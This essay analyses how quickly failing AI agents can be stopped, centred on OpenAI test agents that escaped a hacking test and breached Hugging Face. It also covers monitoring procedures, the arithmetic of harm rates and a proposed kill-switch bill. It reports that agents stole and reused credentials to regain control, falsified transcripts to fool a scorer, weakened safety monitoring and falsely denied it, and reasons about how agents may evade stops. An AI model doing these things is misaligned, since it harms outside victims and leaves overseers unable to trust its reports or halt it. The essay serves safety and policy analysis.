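Most of OpenAI's latency passed before it noticed the problem, whereas Knight Capital spent most of its latency deciding. Counting from the first theft from Hugging Face, 97% of OpenAI's latency had passed before the alert of 19 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

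A team noticed the behaviour around the time it began in late May. Most of the 54 days then passed because people misjudged what they had seen or did not tell the colleagues who needed to know. This account of who knew what comes from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's response. But OpenAI is admitting failure in it, which makes it more credible than an account that cleared the company.

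The agents also did harm in the last five and a half hours. At 14:43 on 19 July, while staff were still investigating the alert, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 16:48 they had taken control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, just over eight hours later.

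Part of this was residual harm from the earlier activity. On 13 July, agents had stolen a key that let them make themselves administrators of the rebuilt service. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the theft, so nobody cancelled the key. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key among material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control.

To stop a model, a company has to know everywhere it is running. OpenAI fully blocked new runs of ExploitGym by 20 July, but the models behind the incident were also in use elsewhere. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. They then discovered another version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

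### A false police tip that took two months to surface

Harm can go unnoticed for longer when it doesn't disrupt anything. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that it took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

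The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. A later stop could not have prevented a single action like this, but faster detection could still have helped, because a prompt warning would have let the police discard the tip before anyone spent time on it. If detectives had taken it seriously, two months would have given them enough time to question an innocent person.

OpenAI's agents brought down a shared service, which forced people to investigate. An agent that submits one form on a public website causes no outage, and the submission looks like ordinary traffic, so a monitor that checks for unusual volumes of activity will probably miss it. To catch it, someone has to examine what the agent wrote.

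### OpenAI's new alert and pause procedure

Since the incident, OpenAI has set time limits for noticing and deciding. Its monitors now examine the reasoning and actions of agents in tests and training runs as well as in internal coding. The procedure, as OpenAI described it in August, works like this:

1. When a monitor flags something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. This is a goal, not a guarantee.
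2. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the run immediately.
3. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page within a short time. For severe problems, OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns that need no human decision.

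Under the third step, a run with a serious alert now stops unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong, whereas on 27 June a run continued unless somebody saw a good reason to stop it.

The new rule may have a gap, because a team might call a real alert a false positive if the behaviour looked normal for a hacking test. The alert of 27 June was real, but the responders underestimated the activity they identified. OpenAI plans to close this gap by listing behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary. It also plans to specify who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. The restart on 7 July did at least as much harm as the earlier decision not to stop.

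### What agents can do in an hour

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, a period of roughly four and a half days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Over the whole period, they averaged one action every 22 seconds. At that rate, if notifying staff and deciding each take the full 30 minutes, the agents can carry out about 160 more actions before the pause. On 11 July, the busiest day, they averaged one every 11 seconds, which would allow about 320 actions in the same hour.

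These counts do not measure harm directly, since most actions failed and a single successful one could open up many machines. The times of actual events are more informative. Suppose the hour had started at each of two moments in the incident:

| Start of the hour | End of the hour | Already done by then | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38: first secrets taken from Hugging Face | 05:38 | Agents had shared Hugging Face credentials with one another (05:04) | First commands run on Hugging Face's machines (16:07) |
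| 19 July, 12:03: alert inside OpenAI | 13:03 | No further key event in OpenAI's timeline | 956 secrets read (14:43), control of an underlying machine (15:59) |

A pause within an hour would thus have been fast enough to prevent most of what followed, although on 11 July the agents needed only 26 minutes to pass the stolen credentials around. Halting one agent after that would have achieved little, because the others already had them. The pause would have had to cover every agent with access to the messages, and Hugging Face would still have had to replace the credentials. At its average rate of about $10 million a minute, Knight would have lost about $600 million in an hour.

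The hour runs from when a monitor flags the behaviour to the decision to pause, so it also leaves out any delay in detecting the behaviour and the time staff take to carry out the pause. OpenAI is developing a tool that can find and halt tests across the whole company by type of task or agent, which should shorten that last step.

False stops could become a problem if the monitor is too sensitive. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Suppose there were 30,000 and the monitor wrongly raised its most serious alert for one in 10,000. Staff would have three false alerts to clear, which is manageable. At one in 100, they would have 300 and could hardly investigate each within 30 minutes. They would then have to pause much legitimate work or start dismissing alerts without reading them closely.

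But late stops disrupt work too. A pause on 27 June would have interrupted one test. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

### Would the monitor have caught it?

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken the full 30 minutes allowed after a page, the pause would have come about a day before the breach. It would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face's machines in that run and prevented at least 12,699 of the 17,613 recorded actions, those from 11 July onwards.

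An alert on 10 July would still have come too late for a customer of Modal, another computing company, because agents had already taken over a program the customer was running there on 9 July. "More than a day" could mean that the alert would have come early enough to prevent that takeover as well, but OpenAI does not give the exact time.

The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made the monitors used in its investigation better at recognising these particular behaviours. If the deployed system includes those improvements, it would catch this misbehaviour more easily than a new kind. OpenAI also does not report how many false alerts the same settings would have produced during ordinary tests, and a monitor that flagged every hacking test would have caught this one too.

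Agents can also interfere with what a monitor reads. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agents' transcripts and found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, mostly because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own monitors and graders read. The new procedure therefore depends on keeping those logs where agents cannot alter them.

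The estimate covers only how much sooner people would have noticed the problem. The alert of 27 June also came in time, two weeks before the break-in, but people decided not to stop. The extra day would have helped only if the staff on duty had followed the new rule and paused.

### Safeguards that OpenAI had switched off

The agents under test lacked several protections that OpenAI provides to its customers. After the incident, OpenAI tried two of these protections on the same kind of task. It describes some of these experiments as preliminary.

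One is "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. It blocks risky actions or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs it tested. Because the review happens before the action, it could have prevented harm that even a fast stop would have been too late to avoid.

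OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions. A review of old records also cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal, and these agents were very persistent. If the reviewer missed one dangerous action in ten, and its errors were independent, an agent that made 20 dangerous attempts would have an 88% chance of getting at least one past it. But if the first blocked action also paused the agent, the same reviewer would stop nine agents out of ten at their first attempt. Auto-review would be much more useful if it triggered a stop as well as blocking individual actions.

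The other protection is the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models in products, along with the software that connects them to their tools. Together, these could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. That is a large effect for a measure that takes so little effort, but it is a favourable result, not an average. The agents in the previous section also had written instructions but still deleted data.

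A hundredfold reduction in misbehaving agents would still have left seven of the 700 that attacked Hugging Face. Those seven might have achieved much less, since the agents depended on one another's discoveries, but they might also have been enough, because it took only one agent to find a set of working credentials and share it with the rest.

OpenAI left these protections off because it runs ExploitGym to learn what a model can do without restrictions, and instructions that make the model more cautious could hide some of its abilities. A reviewer that blocks only actions aimed outside the test environment would not have this drawback, because hacking other companies was never part of the test.

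## Whether shutdown after the fact is enough for fast AI agents

The cases so far suggest a general argument against relying on people to shut down a failing AI agent:

1. The harm a failing system does before a stop depends on its harm rate and on the stop latency.
2. AI agents can act very quickly, and many can act at the same time.
3. People need minutes or longer to understand a failure.
4. So shutdown by people cannot keep harm below a chosen limit when the harm is fast or irreversible.

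The conclusion is right, but it covers fewer failures than it may seem to, and the claim about people needs correcting.

### Testing the premises

The link between harm, rate and latency is almost true by definition, and it underlies Scharre's idea of damage potential. But it leaves out the limit on harm set by what the agent can reach. An agent with access to only one inbox cannot delete anything outside it, however slowly its owner reacts. An owner can therefore limit the harm by restricting the agent's access, even without a faster way to stop it.

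AI agents can do harm quickly mostly because the ordinary software that carries out their commands is fast. A person who sent the same request to Railway would have deleted PocketOS's database just as quickly. The agents don't need to choose their actions quickly to do harm at this speed. Those that attacked Hugging Face together averaged one recorded action every 22 seconds.

Running many agents at once raises the harm rate further. If $N$ faulty agents each do harm at a rate $r$, and their owner can tolerate a total harm of $H_{\max}$, the stop has to work within

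$$L_{\max} = \frac{H_{\max}}{N \times r}$$

Suppose the owner can tolerate 10,000 dollars of harm and each faulty agent does 100 dollars of harm a minute. With one agent, the owner has 100 minutes to stop it. With 100 agents, the owner has one minute, and with 700, the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, less than nine seconds. This assumes that all the agents fail together, which is quite possible if they are copies of the same model. Even at a minute each, checking 700 agents one by one would take 11 hours and 40 minutes.

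The premise about people is the weakest of the three, because people can stop a failure without understanding it. Within about a minute, Yue told OpenClaw to stop, without knowing that it had lost her earlier instruction. Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS without having heard of Power Peg. In March 2020 CME's staff needed about a minute to halt futures trading, with a rehearsed procedure and no discretion over whether to use it. A more accurate premise is that an organisation needs about a minute at best to stop a failure, and far longer if its staff insist on finding the cause first.

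Even a stop that takes a minute is too slow for a deletion that takes nine seconds, and no stop is fast enough when a single action does all the harm. For such actions, the argument against relying on shutdown therefore applies to automatic stops as well as human ones.

### Tasks that unfold slowly

One reply is that many agent tasks take hours or days, which gives people plenty of time to intervene. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, about eleven and a half hours passed between the agents' first theft of secrets and their first commands on the company's machines. Cutting the response time from five minutes to five seconds would achieve very little against an attack like that.

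But a slow task can include a very fast mistake. PocketOS's agent was in the middle of a routine job when it sent the request that deleted the database. If an agent works for eight hours and does all its damage in nine seconds, its supervisor has only those nine seconds to stop it. Long tasks are also harder to supervise, since few people will watch a screen all day for something that almost never happens.

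Slow harm can also be hard to see, as with the false police tip that took two months to surface. The reply holds when the harm builds up over many steps and somebody is looking for it. That is often true of an attack on another company's network, but seldom of a deletion, a payment or a message.

### Bostrom's automatic safeguards and Scharre's human approval

In *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines that far outperform people in nearly every field, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) points out that automation helped both to cause the Flash Crash and to end it. The exchange had foreseen that such events could happen too quickly for people to respond, so it had made its trading pause automatic. Bostrom concludes that safety functions have to be installed in advance and run automatically, because human supervision during operation can be too slow. He expects this to matter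 for superintelligence too.

This conclusion depends only on the final plunge having taken about half a second, not on whether the pause caused prices to recover, which is uncertain. A bigger difficulty is that the designers of a safeguard for a superintelligent machine would have to foresee the failures of something more capable than they are, whereas CME's staff understood how one stop-loss order can trigger the next and could write a rule to detect it. Bostrom accepts this limit, and argues later in the book that restricting such a machine's abilities can only be a temporary measure, so people would also have to get its goals right.

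Scharre expects every complex system to fail eventually, and wants to keep one failure from leading to many. For weapons, Scharre's remedy is to keep a person in the loop, much like a circuit breaker in a financial market. If a weapon has to wait for approval before each attack, a mistake in one attack does not automatically carry over to the next.

His favoured example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It tracks the targets and automatically marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as off limits. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or shell and presses a button to authorise firing. The computer provides speed and precision, and the person is there to handle situations its programmers did not foresee.

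Scharre doesn't think this is always possible. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for approval, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm human operators. He considers these weapons riskier, but notes that their crews are close enough to disable them by hand. Physical access also mattered for Yue, who stopped the agent only when she reached the computer, after her typed commands had failed. Crane couldn't do this because the deletion ran on Railway's machines.

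In the Flash Crash passage, Bostrom worries about an event too fast for people to respond to, while Scharre worries about a situation that nobody programmed the machine to handle. An automatic stop works at any speed, but only for the triggers its designers thought of. A person can respond to events the designers didn't foresee if the action can wait long enough. Scharre notes that in fast chess games, with 30 to 60 seconds per move, a human partner adds nothing to a computer's play and may make it worse. He expects this to become true of slower games as computers improve.

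Requiring a machine to wait for a person's approval before it acts would resolve much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Scharre. The safeguard would be automatic, as Bostrom wants, and a person would still decide, as Scharre wants. Waiting for approval causes a delay, which is acceptable before deleting a database but not when a missile is seconds away. Approval also works only if the person can judge the request. A superintelligent machine might be able to persuade its supervisor to approve almost anything, so Scharre's remedy suits today's weapons and agents much better than the machines in Bostrom's book.

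### Comparing three remedies

Apart from human approval, there are three main ways to reduce reliance on late human shutdown:

| Remedy | When it takes effect | What its designers need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | After the first signs of harm | A warning sign that a computer can measure | Too late for a single irreversible action |
| Pre-action limit | Before the action | A rule that separates harmful actions from useful ones | Misses harmful actions that the rule does not describe |
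| Training the agent to avoid harm and accept correction | While the agent is choosing what to do | Training that carries over to new situations | Nobody can test every situation |

Knight's staff stopped the program, but only after 45 minutes. The firm lacked a rule for stopping it sooner and a limit that could block orders. Its loss is sometimes used as a warning about all control from outside a program. According to *Army of None*, AI and Faith's review of a later book by Scharre, he presents the loss as an example of the risk of an autonomous system "with no ability for humans to intervene". That goes a little too far, because Knight's staff did intervene.

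Such a limit would also have been an external control, and it would probably have worked. At the average rates, even a $200 million position limit would have cut the loss by 97%. The limit needed no information about Power Peg, and it did not depend on SMARS being well designed or helping to enforce it. Knight's case is therefore strong evidence against relying on a late stop, but no evidence against external controls that act early.

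The same kind of limit would reduce the harm from some agent failures. If Claude Code did delete 48,000 files at 466 a second, as one user alleged, a cap of 100 deletions without approval would have stopped it after about a fifth of a second. But such a cap would not have saved PocketOS, which lost everything through one request.

Trading limits are easier to write than limits on agents because money provides a common unit for comparing orders in any share. An agent's actions have no such unit. The request that destroyed PocketOS's database would have been harmless if the volume had held only test data. Submitting a form on a police website is normally fine, and the tip was a problem only because its contents were false. A rule that blocked all deletions and all web forms would make the agent useless for many jobs.

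Agents can also find routes that a rule's author did not consider. OpenAI's staff closed the route agents had used to take control of a shared service, but agents reached the internet again within days. One answer is to block everything except a list of permitted actions. This blocks dangerous actions that nobody has imagined, but also useful ones that nobody put on the list. If the list wrongly blocks 2% of an agent's legitimate steps, the agent has only a 13% chance of completing a 100-step task without help.

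Training could fill some of these gaps. A well-trained agent would recognise that a volume might hold customers' data, or that a police tip ought to be true, without needing a rule for either. It would also be "corrigible", meaning that it would let people correct it or switch it off. But an agent that has been switched off cannot finish its task, so training that rewards only finished tasks may teach an agent to work around attempts to stop it.

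Developers also cannot confirm that the training has worked in every situation. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition programs were generally as good as people but also identified static-like patterns as animals or objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The programs had learned something that normally gave the right answer, and nobody could have predicted from their ordinary performance where it would fail.

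Rare failures matter more when a system is used very often. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces each time it encounters them. Over millions of encounters in a war, it would make hundreds of such attacks. Likewise, an agent that does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000 would cause about 100 disasters a day if its users gave it a million tasks a day.

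Estimates of such small risks can also be badly wrong. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, NASA engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as about 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests the engineers were closer.

Training can have mixed results, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face show. They broke into another company's systems but sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulated the result. This restraint may have come from their training, but they may also have been avoiding detection or had no use for destruction, and a developer could hardly have counted on them to hold back.

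Each remedy misses different failures, so using several together is better than choosing one. If an agent attempts a disastrous action once in 10,000 tasks and a limit blocks nine out of ten such attempts, the rate falls to one in 100,000. The limit will help less if the agent looks for ways around it, because more of the attempts will then be actions the limit doesn't cover. For the same reason, a limit should run on a system that the agent cannot change.

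### Why markets are easier to stop

Exchanges have a central point of control that the people supervising AI agents may lack. Every E-mini trade passes through CME's computer, so CME can stop them all at once. No single company had that position in the PocketOS case, where Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the agent and Railway the storage. A model's supplier can cut off its own customers, but not someone running a downloaded open model at home. Even markets are only partly centralised, and shares kept falling on other exchanges after the E-mini had paused.

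Exchanges also have a signal that computers can measure. A 5% price fall in a few minutes may have a good explanation, but nobody disputes that the price fell. The nearest equivalent for agents, the number of actions, is a poor measure of harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning give better evidence of harm, but they have to interpret language. A sensitive monitor will also cause false stops, as China's circuit breaker did.

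The power to cancel trades is a limited advantage, since the NYSE cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the 148 stocks it reviewed. Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, so good backups can undo more harm than an exchange would. But backups don't help once a file has been stolen or people have read a message.

Perhaps the most important difference is that Knight's program did nothing to avoid being stopped, whereas OpenAI's agents used a stolen key to regain control of a service that staff had rebuilt. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Monitoring that an agent can switch off is a less dependable trigger for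 a shutdown than the share price that triggers a market circuit breaker.

Scharre adds that markets have outside regulators who can halt everyone, whereas in a war nobody can call a "time out". AI agents fall between these cases, because a company can stop the agents it runs, but no outside body in the United States has a general power to halt them. Some members of Congress want to create such a power.

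### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. CFO Dive quotes Lieu as saying that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as carrying out financial transactions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events outside testing would count:

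- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

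The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the shutdown power as meant for systems that can cause catastrophic harm. But only one of the four events requires actual damage. An order would always follow an incident, but if the incident was an agent hiding its actions from a monitor, the Secretary could in principle order a shutdown before the agent had hurt anyone.

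The bill covers systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or switching to an earlier version, for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. These could include something like a pre-action limit, but the bill does not require one.

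Its time limits mostly concern paperwork:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The department writes the detailed rules | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| A company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| A company confirms that it has carried out an order | "As soon as practicable" |
| A company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers that request | Five days |

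The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for the shutdown itself. An appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. The penalty is therefore a serious threat over days, but not over minutes.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Lieu joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority. In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy has a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. In September he asked for unanimous consent to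 advance it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection can block such a request, and Rand Paul blocked this one, according to Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026).

### Which cases an order could have reached

The table sets aside whether the bill would have applied, and asks only whether a government order could have arrived in time:

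| Case | Time available | Could an order have arrived in time? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Nine seconds | No |
| OpenClaw | About four minutes | No |
| Citigroup | 14 minutes | No |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Almost certainly not |
| False police tip | None, because it was a single action | No |
| Hugging Face | More than two days after the first theft | Yes, if the government had known |

At Knight's average rate, its loss passed $100 million, the bill's damage threshold, after about ten minutes. Three senior officials would then have had 35 minutes to hear of the problem, confer and issue an order, on a morning when Knight's own staff did not know the size of the loss. (The bill would not have covered a conventional program like SMARS anyway.)

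Only the attack on Hugging Face lasted long enough, and it may fall outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes "red-teaming", or testing by simulated attack, but defines it as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could argue that its test was still running. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the exclusion was not a response to this case. Amending the bill to cover agents that escape from a test would be sensible.

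Even then, the government would have needed to know about the attack. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with it until 19 or 20 July, about a week after the last recorded action against Hugging Face. With 15 days to report, OpenAI could have waited until early August. On 29 July, before that deadline, it shut down the last version of the model that it found. An order could still have helped by making OpenAI search for that version sooner, since the bill would require the department to verify that a shutdown was complete.

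If the reporting period had instead begun with the alert of 27 June, a report on the last permitted day would have arrived on 12 July, a day after the agents first took secrets from Hugging Face. With a 24-hour limit, it would have arrived on 28 June, almost two weeks before the theft. But the staff who handled the alert saw no need to stop the test, so they might not have seen a need to file a report either.
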